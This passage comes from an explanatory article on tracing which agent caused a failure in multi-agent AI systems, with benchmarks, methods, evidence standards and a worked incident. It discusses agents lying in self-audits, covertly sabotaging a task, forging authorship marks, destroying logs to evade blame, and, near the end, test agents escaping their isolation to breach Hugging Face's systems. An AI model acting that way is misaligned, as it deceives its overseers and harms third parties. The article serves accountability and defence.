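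So P, C and B can each be the right answer for the same four steps. The company would probably want to fix both P's naming and C's checking, but a benchmark that accepts only one answer would mark one of these wrong.

When no single correction would have saved the run, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the step whose correction reduces the failure most. It estimates this by correcting the steps in order and crediting each one with the improvement it adds. This gives an odd result in the earlier case where A and B both marked the table for deletion. Correcting A's mark changes nothing, and then correcting B's saves the table, so B gets all the credit only because it marked the table second. Shapley values would divide the credit equally.

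People find these runs hard to label even with an agreed definition. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failures for Zhang and colleagues, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Before discussing the cases, Chen and colleagues' annotators had agreement scores of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of a judge's "errors" are therefore probably disagreements about the label.

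### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues published their labelled failures in May 2025 as Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Software assembled most of these systems, and their runs have at most ten steps. The rest of the logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and some of its runs exceed 100 steps.

The researchers prompted a judge in three ways. In "all at once", the judge reads the whole log. In "step by step", it reads one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. In "binary search", it picks the half of the log that it thinks contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step is left. The table averages GPT-4o's results over short and long runs, with and without the correct answer to the task.

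| Method | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Different methods achieved the best scores for identifying the agent (53.5%) and the step (14.2%). A judge that sees the whole log can compare the agents but tends to miss the exact step in so much text, and it found the step less often than random guessing would. On the longest runs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to almost zero for all three methods.

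A near miss can still save a person a lot of reading. On the Magentic-One runs, the all-at-once judge chose a step within five steps of the labelled one 43.1% of the time. But *Who Broke the System?* (2026) tested several methods with a small model and found that many predictions on these runs were more than 30 steps off.

### Where scores stand now

Wang and colleagues report that DCFA reached a step accuracy of at most 53.2% on the short runs in Who&When and 24.1% on the long ones. In 2025, the best of the three original methods reached 25.5% and 8.8% with GPT-4o. The original methods reached at most 34.1% and 15.5% with the newer models that Wang and colleagues used, so better models account for only part of the gain.

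*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) tested eight strategies in October 2026 on 1,228 failed runs from Who&When and a successor, Who&When Pro. Without seeing the correct answers, the paper's own method had the best or joint-best step accuracy on all five subsets of the data, 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points above all-at-once judging with the same model. Researchers injected the failures in Who&When Pro, which may make them easier to find than natural ones.

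BLADE checks whether an agent faithfully used the information it received from another step. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. Tracing where the information came from would connect these steps but wouldn't show where the mistake was made. In the experiments, tracing alone gave mixed results, while checking how agents used the information raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on the four subsets examined. In the four-step run above, such a check should show that B passed on P's mistake and didn't introduce one.

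Finding the step where a run went wrong is still harder than finding the responsible agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found this for every method it compared on Who&When. It also found that two methods that follow the structure of a run lost accuracy in identifying the agent on some of the longer logs, perhaps because they miss failures that don't fit the structure they look for.

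### What fuller traces add

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote, but not the prompt and history it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers working from such logs couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures. In the example, an output-only log would show B's command but not whether B's prompt included a catalogue entry listing the table as live. B ignored a warning if the entry was there, but otherwise had little reason to doubt P.

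In April 2026, researchers released TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs that includes the agents' inputs, the tool results and the design of each system. They then removed parts of the record to see how much each part mattered. The judge in the table could search the trace instead of reading it all at once, and it was given the correct outcome.

| What the judge could use | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
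|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Everything except the system's set-up | 57% | 23% |
| The full trace | 66% | 30% |
| The full trace and the ability to rerun steps | 67% | 33% |

Recording the inputs raised step accuracy from 19% to 30%, a much larger gain than replay gave. Storing prompts is also easier than keeping a system in a state where it can run again. However, the replay here was fairly basic, so the comparison may understate what replay can do.

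Early mistakes were especially hard to find in the Magentic-One runs. Step accuracy was 8% when the decisive step came in the first third of the run and 52% when it came in the last third. A planner's mistake may not have visible effects until much later. If P gave B the wrong name at the start of a long job, a judge could easily blame whoever was acting when the trouble became obvious.

### Testing hypotheses and building graphs

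*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts with the type of error instead of the agent. The method turns each error type in a fixed list into a hypothesis, such as "An agent deviated from the specified task requirements". A model reads the whole transcript and decides whether it supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The model then names an agent only for the supported hypotheses.

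This order suits errors that no single agent's messages reveal. P's instruction and B's command each look normal, and the mismatch appears only when someone compares them with the original request to clear out old copies. The method can also leave a hypothesis undecided when the evidence is weak.

Qiao and colleagues evaluated VerifyMAS using F1, which penalizes both false accusations and missed culprits. With GPT-4.1 on Who&When, VerifyMAS raised the score for identifying the type of error from 7.0% to 13.1%, but the score for identifying the agent barely changed, from 42.3% to 42.9%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent score fell from 55.6% to 43.3%. The score for identifying both the agent and the error correctly stayed below 8% for every model without special training.

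DCFA first lists everything in the transcript that looks slightly wrong, then builds a graph of how the steps depend on each other. It draws an arrow from one step to a later one only if a model judges that the later step wouldn't have happened without the earlier one, and that the earlier one was enough to cause it. The model uses this graph to propose a decisive step. DCFA then searches the neighbouring steps for one whose correction would bring the outcome closer to the right answer.

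In one Magentic-One run, the agents had to find a missing character in a short program. At step 8, the web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions, and at step 9 the orchestrator passed them on unchecked. At step 12, another agent made up a solution from them. DCFA chose step 12 because it estimated that correcting either earlier step would have helped but not fully fixed the failure.

Instead of replaying the run, DCFA uses a language model to predict how the corrected transcript would end, so its "counterfactual" is another judgement by a model. DCFA also needs the correct outcome, which is known for the deleted table because everyone agrees that the live table should have been kept.

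Across six models, DCFA averaged 44.8% step accuracy on the short Who&When runs and 20.7% on the long ones. The best of the five other methods compared averaged 32.3% and 16.7%. The full DCFA method takes about 300 seconds per case, compared with 15 for all-at-once judging. It spends most of that time searching neighbouring steps, which raised overall accuracy only from 30.1% to 32.7%, so many users could reasonably leave the search out.

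### Letting the agents audit themselves

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) asks the agents that did the work to decide what was responsible. Each agent reviews its own conduct and what it saw of the others, then the agents share their reports and question each other. Finally, each agent votes in private on which components were at fault, and the protocol adds up the votes.

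On 121 short runs from Who&When, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the model, the full protocol named the right agent 57.9% of the time, compared with 30.6% for a single judge. That gap probably overstates the protocol's benefit, because the protocol always names the correct number of responsible agents, which was one in these runs. The judge could name more than one, and its answer had to match exactly, so naming an innocent agent along with the responsible one counted as a failure.

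The researchers also removed parts of the protocol to see which ones helped. The table gives the results with DeepSeek. TradingAgents is a simulated investment firm with twelve agents, and the researchers made one of them misbehave in each run.

| What agents did before voting | Who&When | TradingAgents |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge, no vote | 30.6% | 53.9% |
| Read the log only | 59.5% | 83.3% |
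| Wrote their own report | 55.4% | 85.3% |
| Also read everyone's reports | 57.9% | 36.3% |
| Also questioned each other | 57.9% | 66.7% |

With DeepSeek, nearly all the gain came from asking several agents separately. But on TradingAgents, writing a report first raised the accuracy of two smaller models by 17 and 29 points.

Sharing the reports made attribution much worse on TradingAgents. One analyst's data feed contained a harmless oddity, results dated later than the simulated day, and most of the reports mentioned it. After reading them, many agents kept their original suspect and added that analyst to their vote. The innocent analyst then received at least as many votes as the culprit. The share of cases in which all twelve agents voted identically rose from zero to 55%, so unanimous votes would have misled an investigator who treated them as reliable.

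If the company used this approach for the deleted table, it should ask P, A, B and C separately and keep their answers apart. This would use more tokens than a single judge. Independent reports and votes used 5 to 23 times as many in the two systems where the researchers measured both, and the full protocol used up to 111 times as many.

### When the suspects write the evidence

Self-audit is less reliable when one of the auditors is the responsible agent. If B deleted the table, it can try to hide this by writing a false report and voting for A. One false vote among four may not change the result, but A and B could be copies of one model with the same fault, which would make two of the four votes unreliable.

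The POIROT tests provide little evidence about lying, because the planted faults were in the agents' original work and not in their votes. In the closest case, a trading agent was supposed to argue for an investment but quietly undermined the argument. The protocol identified it in only 3 of 51 runs. A company would most want to catch this kind of agent, which appears to do its job while working against it.

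The value of self-audit depends on who wrote the record that the agents read. If the harness logged the tool calls and nobody could alter the log, the agents' votes are only interpretations of it, and an investigator can check each vote against it. For example, B's claim that A sent the command fails if the database recorded B's own credential. If the agents wrote the log themselves, a vote may just repeat what the culprit wrote there, so self-audit adds very little, however many agents take part.

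Asking the agents is still worthwhile, because one may point to something an outsider would overlook, such as a message from P that contradicted the catalogue. The investigator should treat such an answer as a lead to check and give the vote itself little weight.

### Text that has lost its author labels

Judges also have trouble when the transcript doesn't show who wrote what. This can happen when someone pastes the agents' work into an email or report without the names and the breaks between messages.

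*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which puts a faint statistical mark in each agent's text as the agent generates it. A language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a list of probabilities. Each agent has a secret key that slightly raises the chances of some tokens and lowers the chances of others, in a pattern that also depends on the preceding tokens. A reader wouldn't notice the mark, and the researchers found no significant loss of accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

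An auditor who holds all the keys can later calculate how well each token fits each agent's pattern. Individual tokens prove almost nothing, so the auditor averages over a window of text:

score of agent a at position t = [xₜ(a) + xₜ₊₁(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)] ÷ w,

where x is the fit of one token and w is the number of tokens in the window. If B's key gives the highest score for one stretch and A's for the next, B probably wrote the first stretch and A the second. The auditor places a boundary where the lead changes.

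Nian and colleagues summarise the results in *Auditable Agents*, reporting that the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent in teams of four to six. They also report how well a judge identified the agent responsible for a failure when all the names had been removed. The next table combines those figures with the original paper's scores for intact labels.

| Judge's method | Labels intact, no marks | Labels intact, marks | Labels removed, no marks | Labels removed, marks |
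|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3% | 54.2% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 33.1% | 0.0% | 21.5% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 42.7% | 0.0% | 22.0% |

The marks help the judge name the responsible agent, but much less than the comparison with zero suggests, because a judge that doesn't know the agents' names can hardly name one correctly. The scores for intact labels without marks are the same as those for the short Who&When runs, where picking an agent at random from a list would be right 29.1% of the time. If the tests without labels used the same runs, the judge did worse with the recovered labels than random guessing would have. The marks are more useful for finding out who wrote a passage than who caused a failure.

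The marks would do little for the deletion command, which is probably too short for a reliable average. A long report by B would be a better candidate. The method also assumes that agents are honest and that each applies its mark. Heavy rewriting wears the marks away, and the researchers didn't test agents that forge or suppress them. If A had B's key, A's text could carry B's mark, just as a stolen signing key lets A sign as B. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues say that this kind of recovery is no substitute for good logging.

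### Repair or a finding against someone

A judge that identifies the right agent two times in three is useful for repair. If it points to P's instruction, an engineer can read that message, correct the name and run the job on a copy of the database. If the judge is wrong, the engineer loses some time, but the test will usually reveal the mistake.

Judges can also help to find patterns over many failures. In the Magentic-One runs, judges correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible under all three prompting methods, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. But this fails if the judges keep wrongly blaming the same agent. In the TradingAgents tests, a single judge tended strongly to blame the analyst with the odd data feed, so a company that counted its verdicts would have repaired the wrong agent. In 85 runs where something else was at fault,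 the judge named that analyst 36 to 68 times, depending on the model.

A finding against a party needs much stronger evidence. If an outside supplier provides B and the company wants the supplier to pay for the lost data, a judge's verdict against B would be weak support for the claim. The judge may have used a definition of "decisive" that the supplier never accepted, and its accuracy on benchmark runs may not carry over to this system. Judges may also blame an agent when none is at fault. Wang and colleagues describe DCFA as a diagnostic tool, not an automated means of deciding accountability.

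A language model judge's verdict adds no evidence to the logs, because the judge only read the logs. If the judge cites P's message at 14:00 and the catalogue entry for the table, the investigator should check both and base the finding on them. The supplier can then dispute what the records show without arguing about how a language model reached its answer.

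## When to withhold attribution

Even after careful work, the records may not support a name. An investigator should withhold attribution if any of these conditions holds:

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Consistent histories name different agents | Would any available record differ between the histories? |
| No entry contains a required field | Which fields does the question need, and does any log have them? |
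| The evidence is too weak for the kind of claim | Who controls the records, and has anyone tested the cause? |
| No individual made the difference | Would removing any one agent have prevented the loss? |
| The probability is below what the stakes demand | Does naming the agent have a lower expected cost than withholding? |

### Histories that leave the same records

Engineers who study machine faults have made the test for rival histories precise. In 1995 Sampath and colleagues called a fault diagnosable if an observer who can't see it can always work out, within a limited number of further events, that it occurred. The observer can't do this if some fault-free run would look the same however long they watched.

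Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives four small example systems. Each normally shows the signal p at every step, and the observer can't see errors directly.

| What the observer sees when an error occurs | Can the observer identify it? |
|---|---|
| p at the error and once more, then r forever | Yes, two steps later |
| p forever | Never |
| A blank at the moment of the error, then p forever | Yes, at once |
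| p for any number of steps, then r forever | Yes, but with no limit on the delay |

Sampath and colleagues' definition excludes the system with no limit on the delay. Bollig also gives a looser definition, G(φ → F K P φ), that includes it. This means it is always true (G) that if the fault φ occurs, the observer will eventually (F) know (K) that it occurred in the past (P).

The database log is like the system that shows p forever, because no later entry will show which worker used the shared credential. The log does show that someone deleted the table. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) calls a fault "diagnosable" if we can detect that it occurred and "isolatable" if we can identify its type. If we treat "A sent the command" and "B sent the command" as two types of fault, the deletion is diagnosable from the database log but not isolatable.

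Sometimes the investigator only needs to wait. Suppose one of two workers has deleted a file, and the job scheduler puts a receipt in a worker's folder within ten minutes of any deletion by that worker. Both folders may be empty at first, but one will contain a receipt once the ten minutes have passed. If the scheduler had no deadline, an empty folder would never be enough to rule out a worker. Bollig's monitors return "true", "false" or "?", and a "?" can change as more events arrive. An investigator who withholds a finding should likewise state whether further evidence is due or the question will stay open.

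Conflicting records make the test for attribution harder to pass. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022) covers systems in which the same run can produce different observations. In such a system, a fault is diagnosable only if, after a limited delay, every run that could have produced the observations contains the fault. This standard is too strict for most purposes. The harness log sometimes lists the wrong worker, so an entry naming A is possible whether A or another worker acted, and the investigator could almost never name anyone. If no record could distinguish these two histories, the investigator should withhold the name. If only fallible records distinguish them, the investigator has to estimate how probable each one is.

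A company can run this test before anything goes wrong. It describes two hypothetical runs that differ only in which worker deletes a table, then lists what each run would leave in every log. If the lists are identical, the company couldn't tell from its logs which worker had deleted the table.

### Fields that no log contains

Nian and colleagues distinguish three possible outcomes when checking a rule against a record: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the question is undecidable. They prove that a rule is undecidable for a run if any one of the fields it requires is missing from every entry that could help decide it.

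Suppose the company's log has fields for the time, the sender and the command, but none for approvals. It could contain 10,000 entries about the afternoon of the deletion without showing whether C approved the command. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the result isn't deep, but in practice it means that one missing field can make a whole class of rules uncheckable, no matter how many events are logged.

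The result depends on which fields count as required. Suppose a single rule requires deletions to have C's approval and to happen during office hours. A deletion at 3 a.m. breaks the rule whether or not C approved it, so the investigator can establish this violation without the approval field, although establishing compliance would require it. The result also applies only to the record under examination. C's own message history might still contain the approval, so the investigator should check it before concluding that the question is undecidable.

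Missing log fields can prevent one kind of attribution but not another. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which one agent delegates a task to another, which then calls an outside service through a third-party tool. The log records the call but not the delegation, so the investigator can identify the agent that made the call but not who assigned the work. If the company's log showed B's command without any link to P's instruction, the finding should name B as the executor and withhold attribution for the rest of the chain.

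Nian and colleagues measure the problem by the share of rules that can be decided from the record. If a company has 20 rules and four depend on an approval field that its log lacks, the share is 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8. Adding the field would raise the share to 1 for future incidents but would not change it for past ones.

### Evidence that supports a weaker claim

A record can be good enough to guide a repair but too weak to justify accusing an outside company. In HANSARD, Sardianos and colleagues define four tiers of evidence and limit what an investigator may claim at each. In the table, a trust domain is a part of the system that one party controls.

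| Tier | Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account pieced together from the trace | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed trace from one witness, with proofs of integrity and completeness | A description of the record, and advice on repairs |
| E2 | E1, plus replays that show an effect, with the uncertainty stated | A claim about the cause |
| E3 | E2, plus support from independent witnesses in separate trust domains | A claim that names a principal |

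Naming a principal requires independent witnesses because a dishonest recorder can seal a false log, and exposing it may take records kept by another organisation.

Suppose an outside supplier provides B, while the company runs the harness, the database and the log store. The company's sealed log lists B as the sender, and replays show that B's command caused the loss. This evidence reaches E2, so the company can make a claim about the cause, but it can't yet hold the supplier responsible by name. A log from an independent database host that also shows B's own credential would provide the missing support. A second log kept by the company wouldn't, nor would copies of the company's entries stored on an independent host.

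Sardianos and colleagues expect E1 evidence to be the most common because it is easy to obtain. They warn that investigations produce "high-confidence misattributions" by using it to accuse a named party.

The company's advance preparations also limit the tier a finding can reach. Without sealed recording, every finding stays at E0. E1 and E2 become possible if the company has listed the channels it records, prepared for replays and declared its thresholds. E3 also requires a standing arrangement with other organisations. Under this scheme, the four observations from 14:02 support only a hypothesis, however carefully they are studied afterwards.

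This is a sensible rule for planning, but it seems too strict as a rule of evidence. The database host might keep signed logs that nobody at the company had thought about, and it would be odd to ignore them. The tiers also don't measure probability. The company's own records might make it 99% likely that B sent the command and still fall short of E3. Two independent witnesses could also both be wrong because A had stolen B's key. An investigator needs to check both the source of the evidence and its strength.

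### Losses that no individual caused

In the earlier case where A and B both marked the customer table for deletion, removing either mark alone would have changed nothing. The investigator should name both agents and not single out either as the cause. In the case of diffuse causation, each agent's action was necessary but all three agents followed their instructions, so the finding should describe the combination of actions and the rule about idle tables that made it dangerous.

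Other losses are not caused by any agent. Suppose a storage fault destroys the customer table while A is deleting temporary files. A's transcript is full of deletions, so someone reading it to find a culprit will probably blame A wrongly.

Du and Chen simulated 300 accidents in which an outside event caused the harm and no agent contributed. Language-model judges named an agent in every run under all three prompting methods, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. A statistical detector that picks the most unusual message also named an agent every time. *Audita* named no agent in any of the 300 accidents.

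*Audita*'s result follows from its design, since it considers only agents whose messages have a recorded path to the outcome, and here none did. The judges' result is more informative, because if a judge names an agent whether or not one is responsible, its answer is no evidence that any agent is. The main model in the study, Qwen2.5-72B, is old, and newer models may more often decline to name an agent. Before relying on a judge, a company should include some accidents with no responsible agent in its tests and count how often the judge names one anyway.

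### How probable is probable enough?

When the records favour one agent without excluding the others, the decision depends on the costs of being wrong. Let p be the probability that A sent the command, W the cost of naming A wrongly, and N the cost of withholding the name. Naming A has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, so it is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × W ≤ N, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − N ÷ W.

Suppose naming the wrong agent carries a loss of 10 and withholding carries a loss of 1 (all losses here are invented). The threshold for naming an agent is then 1 − 1 ÷ 10 = 0.9. The earlier calculation, which assumed a harness log that is right 95% of the time and no outsider, gave A a probability of 0.83. Naming A would have an expected loss of 0.17 × 10 = 1.7, compared with 1 for withholding, so withholding is better.

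Suspending a worker is a separate decision with its own costs. Suppose suspending an innocent worker costs 1, and leaving a guilty one running costs 20 because it may delete something else. The company should suspend a worker if

p × 20 > (1 − p) × 1, or equivalently p > 1 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.05.

The table applies both rules to A and B, using the two figures for the log's accuracy from the earlier calculation. It leaves out A's denial and assumes that network records have ruled out an outsider.

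| Harness log right | Worker | Probability | Cost of naming | Cost of suspending | Cost of leaving it running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | A | 0.83 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 16.5 |
| 95% | B | 0.17 | 8.3 | 0.83 | 3.5 |
| 70% | A | 0.37 | 6.3 | 0.63 | 7.4 |
| 70% | B | 0.63 | 3.7 | 0.37 | 12.6 |

Naming a worker has a loss above 1 in every row, and suspending a worker always has a smaller loss than leaving it running. The company should therefore suspend both workers and name neither. It doesn't need to know which of the two accuracy figures is right, even though each makes a different worker the more likely sender.

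Suspending both workers is a precaution that the company can reverse the next day. It may look unfair, since at least one of them is probably innocent, so the record should describe it as a reversible precaution. If A and B are the only workers and customers depend on them, the loss from suspending both may be far greater than 2, and the company could instead restrict them to read-only access.

The threshold for naming an agent also depends on how the attribution will be used. If an engineer only wants to know which worker to test first, a wrong guess might be twice as bad as no guess, which lowers the threshold to 0.5. A claim against B's supplier needs a much higher threshold. The harm from a wrong attribution must include the harm to the party named, because a company that counts only the harm to itself will accuse outsiders too readily. Even with a threshold of 0.9 and accurate probabilities,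 one in ten of the findings that only just reach the threshold will be wrong.

### Reporting a set of suspect steps

An investigator who cannot settle on one agent can report a set of possibilities instead of naming no one. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the steps of a failed run. It adapts conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning a model's scores into sets of possible answers, to return an unbroken stretch of steps. The method guarantees that the stretch will contain the decisive error in at least a chosen share of runs, such as 80%.

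One version of the method works as follows:

1. A language model scores every step in a failed run by how likely it is to be the decisive error.
2. For each of 99 failures with known answers, add up the scores from the first step to the decisive one, and divide by the length of the run.
3. Sort the 99 results. The 80th smallest is the threshold.
4. In a new failure, keep adding steps from the start for as long as the same calculation stays at or below the threshold.

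The guarantee comes from ranking the results. If the new failure is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all of them are sorted. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no larger than the threshold, and whenever it is, the stretch includes the decisive step.

In the earlier four-step run, P names the wrong table, B asks for approval, C approves and B sends the command. Suppose the model gives these steps invented scores of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the threshold is 0.25. The running results are 0.10, 0.125, 0.20 and 0.325, so the method keeps the first three steps. The investigator can report that the decisive error is probably among them, but P, B and C all remain candidates.

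The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor. Poor scores only make the stretches longer, as happened on Who&When, the benchmark of labelled failures described earlier. With a target of 80%, the best method for unbroken stretches removed only about 31% of the steps on average, so a person would still have to read more than two-thirds of each run. On one set of mathematics runs with mostly early errors, the share removed was 71%. GPT-4o-mini supplied the scores in both cases, and on mathematics runs it identified the decisive step no better than random guessing, so a stronger model could probably shorten the stretches.

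Feng and colleagues also used the stretches to decide where to restart failed mathematics runs. Restarting at the beginning of the stretch succeeded in 68% to 77% of runs, compared with 67% to 76% for restarting at the single most suspicious step. These differences are within the margin of error, so the guarantee brought little practical gain in this use.

The guarantee assumes that the new failure resembles the old ones and that every failed run has exactly one decisive error, so it doesn't cover failures with two redundant causes or accidents with no culprit. It also holds only on average over many runs. If a stretch contains only B's steps, the probability that B is responsible isn't necessarily 80%, because the method may be wrong more often in such cases.

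### When other agents influence the judge

Hu and Su found in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (September 2026) that pressure from other agents can void the guarantee conformal prediction gives. They calibrated language models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone, so that the set of possible answers contained the correct one 90% of the time. When they added an invented conversation in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer to each question, the share of sets containing the correct answer fell to 74%.

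The share of sets containing the right answer fell most in uncertain cases, dropping from 87% to 47% on questions where the models had low confidence but the sets had usually still contained the right answer. An attacker could find many vulnerable questions without knowing the answers. When the attacker targeted only the 10% of questions on which the models were least confident, the share fell from 92% to 52% for those questions but only from 90% to 86% overall, so a company that monitored the overall share might not notice.

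Pressure from the other agents also defeated a common safeguard, in which the system acts on an answer if the set contains no others and otherwise refers the question to a person. Hu and Su looked at questions where the other agents had changed a correct answer into a wrong one. A combination of four models acted on the wrong answer in 12% of these cases, and the largest single model, Qwen2.5-32B, did so in 71%. When the other agents disagreed among themselves, the sets contained the right answer slightly more often than before.

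These experiments used small open models and general-knowledge questions, so the figures don't apply directly to attribution. But a judge that reads a transcript in which P, A and C all blame B is in a similar position, and agents in the earlier self-audit test converged on blaming an innocent analyst after reading each other's reports. A company that wants a guarantee should calibrate its judge on transcripts that contain such accusations, including false ones, or remove the accusations before the judge reads them.

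### Does withholding reward destroying records?

Withholding attribution when evidence is missing gives a guilty agent or its owner a reason to destroy evidence. This is a serious objection to withholding, and better logging only partly addresses it.

The earlier theorem by Du and Chen shows that destroying evidence can't get a guilty agent certified as innocent. *Audita* reports a range for each agent's responsibility. If the sealed record shows that an agent's degree of responsibility is at least r, the upper end of the range never falls below r, however many entries someone deletes. If the lower end falls, the report lists the missing messages and who wrote them.

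In the case of the two marks, A and B each have a degree of 1/2. Suppose someone deletes A's mark from the record:

| Agent | Range before the deletion | Range after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 |

A's range now includes 0, because A might never have marked the table. In that case B's mark would have been the only cause, so B's range includes 1. The guarantee holds only if someone published a seal before the deletion and a copy of the seal that includes each message's author survives.

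The theorem makes the destruction visible, but A can still gain from it. A reader who gives every agent the benefit of the doubt will judge A by the lower end of its range, which has fallen from 1/2 to 0. Presuming that A is guilty isn't a good remedy, because *Audita* identifies who wrote the missing message but not who deleted it. If missing messages counted against the agents that wrote them, B could frame A by destroying A's records. The consequences should instead fall on whoever had the duty to keep the records, which in the example is the company that runs the log store.

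European law takes a similar approach in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. It covers software and, according to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Two articles make this easier:

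- Under Article 9, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case.
- Under Article 10, a court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence that Article 9 requires. It can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if proof would be "excessively difficult", as National Law Review reports, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant must still show that what the court is to presume is likely.

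The defendant can rebut these presumptions. Suppose agents A and B are part of a household accounting app, and one of them deletes a family's records. The family could win its claim against the app's manufacturer even if no one established which agent sent the command. The manufacturer could use good logs to contest the presumption, so it would lose its best defence if it destroyed them.

The directive leaves some gaps. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the duty to disclose covers evidence "at the disposal of the manufacturer". A manufacturer that erased its logs long before the claim could argue that it has nothing to disclose. The family would then have to rely on the presumption for complex cases. The directive also protects individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so the company in the main example couldn't use it to recover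 its losses. A separate AI Liability Directive would have added a presumption of causation, but as Sardianos and colleagues note, the EU withdrew the proposal.

Businesses can fill some of this gap by contract. The company and B's supplier could agree who must keep which records, for how long, and what each side may presume if they are missing. The company can also make destroying records less useful to the agents. A worker whose log has disappeared will usually have a probability of guilt well above 0.05, so the company can keep it suspended even though nobody has named it as responsible.

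### What a withheld finding should contain

A finding of "inconclusive" is useful only with an explanation. The next engineer needs to know what the investigator established, and a party under suspicion needs enough detail to dispute the reasoning. The table gives a possible finding for the deletion at 14:02, using the same invented figures and the assumption that network records rule out an outsider.

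| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which agent instance sent the deletion command? |
| Established | One deletion command reached the database at 14:02 under the shared credential |
| Still possible | A sent it, or B sent it |
| Reason for withholding | A's probability is between 0.37 and 0.83, and the company requires 0.9 to name an agent |
| Evidence never collected | Separate credentials, and tests of the harness log's accuracy |
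| Evidence lost | None known |
| What would change the finding | Tests showing that the harness log is right at least 97.3% of the time, or another independent source, as accurate as the monitor, that names A |
| Action in the meantime | Restore the table, issue separate credentials, and suspend A and B until the tests are complete |

The same calculation shows what would change the finding. The probability that A took the action would reach 0.9 if the log were right 97.3% of the time. If the log is right 95% of the time, another source that names A and is right 80% of the time would raise the probability to 0.95. With these figures in the report, the company can see which evidence is worth paying for, and the investigator will find it harder to move the threshold later.

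The finding should distinguish evidence the company never collected from evidence that has disappeared. The first calls for a change to the logging system, while the second calls for an inquiry into who had access to the records.

Investigators who withhold attribution must not word the finding so that it accidentally clears someone, and the same applies when a search of replays finds no cause. For the deleted table, they can accurately write that "the evidence doesn't show which worker sent the command", but not that "neither worker was at fault".

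Even a list of possible senders can do harm, because readers may treat everyone on it as a suspect. If an outside supplier provides B, the company should give the supplier the full finding and a chance to respond, and leave B's name out of any public account. The company should also set a date to review the finding, so that an innocent worker's suspension doesn't become permanent because nobody ran the tests.

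## A worked case: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents to test how well its models could attack software. Hugging Face could see what the intruder did but not who was behind it, while OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but didn't know they recorded a break-in.

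The test was ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI meant to keep the agents offline and apart from each other. But they all installed software from the same internal package store, Artifactory, and some found ways to leave messages there and reach the internet through it.

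Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and two of its staff members wrote the second account with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, blamed the intrusion on "an autonomous AI agent system" and named no operator. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data.

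On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on Artifactory led OpenAI's responders to the ExploitGym runs. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory.

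The credentials alone showed only a possible connection, because two attackers could hold the same stolen password. The hostname was better evidence because it belonged to a system inside OpenAI. Each company had collected its records before they compared them, so the match provides the independent support that the evidence tiers described earlier require for naming a principal. Later agreement between the published accounts is weaker evidence because the accounts shared sources. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page postmortem, and METR relied on both companies' timelines for some technical details.

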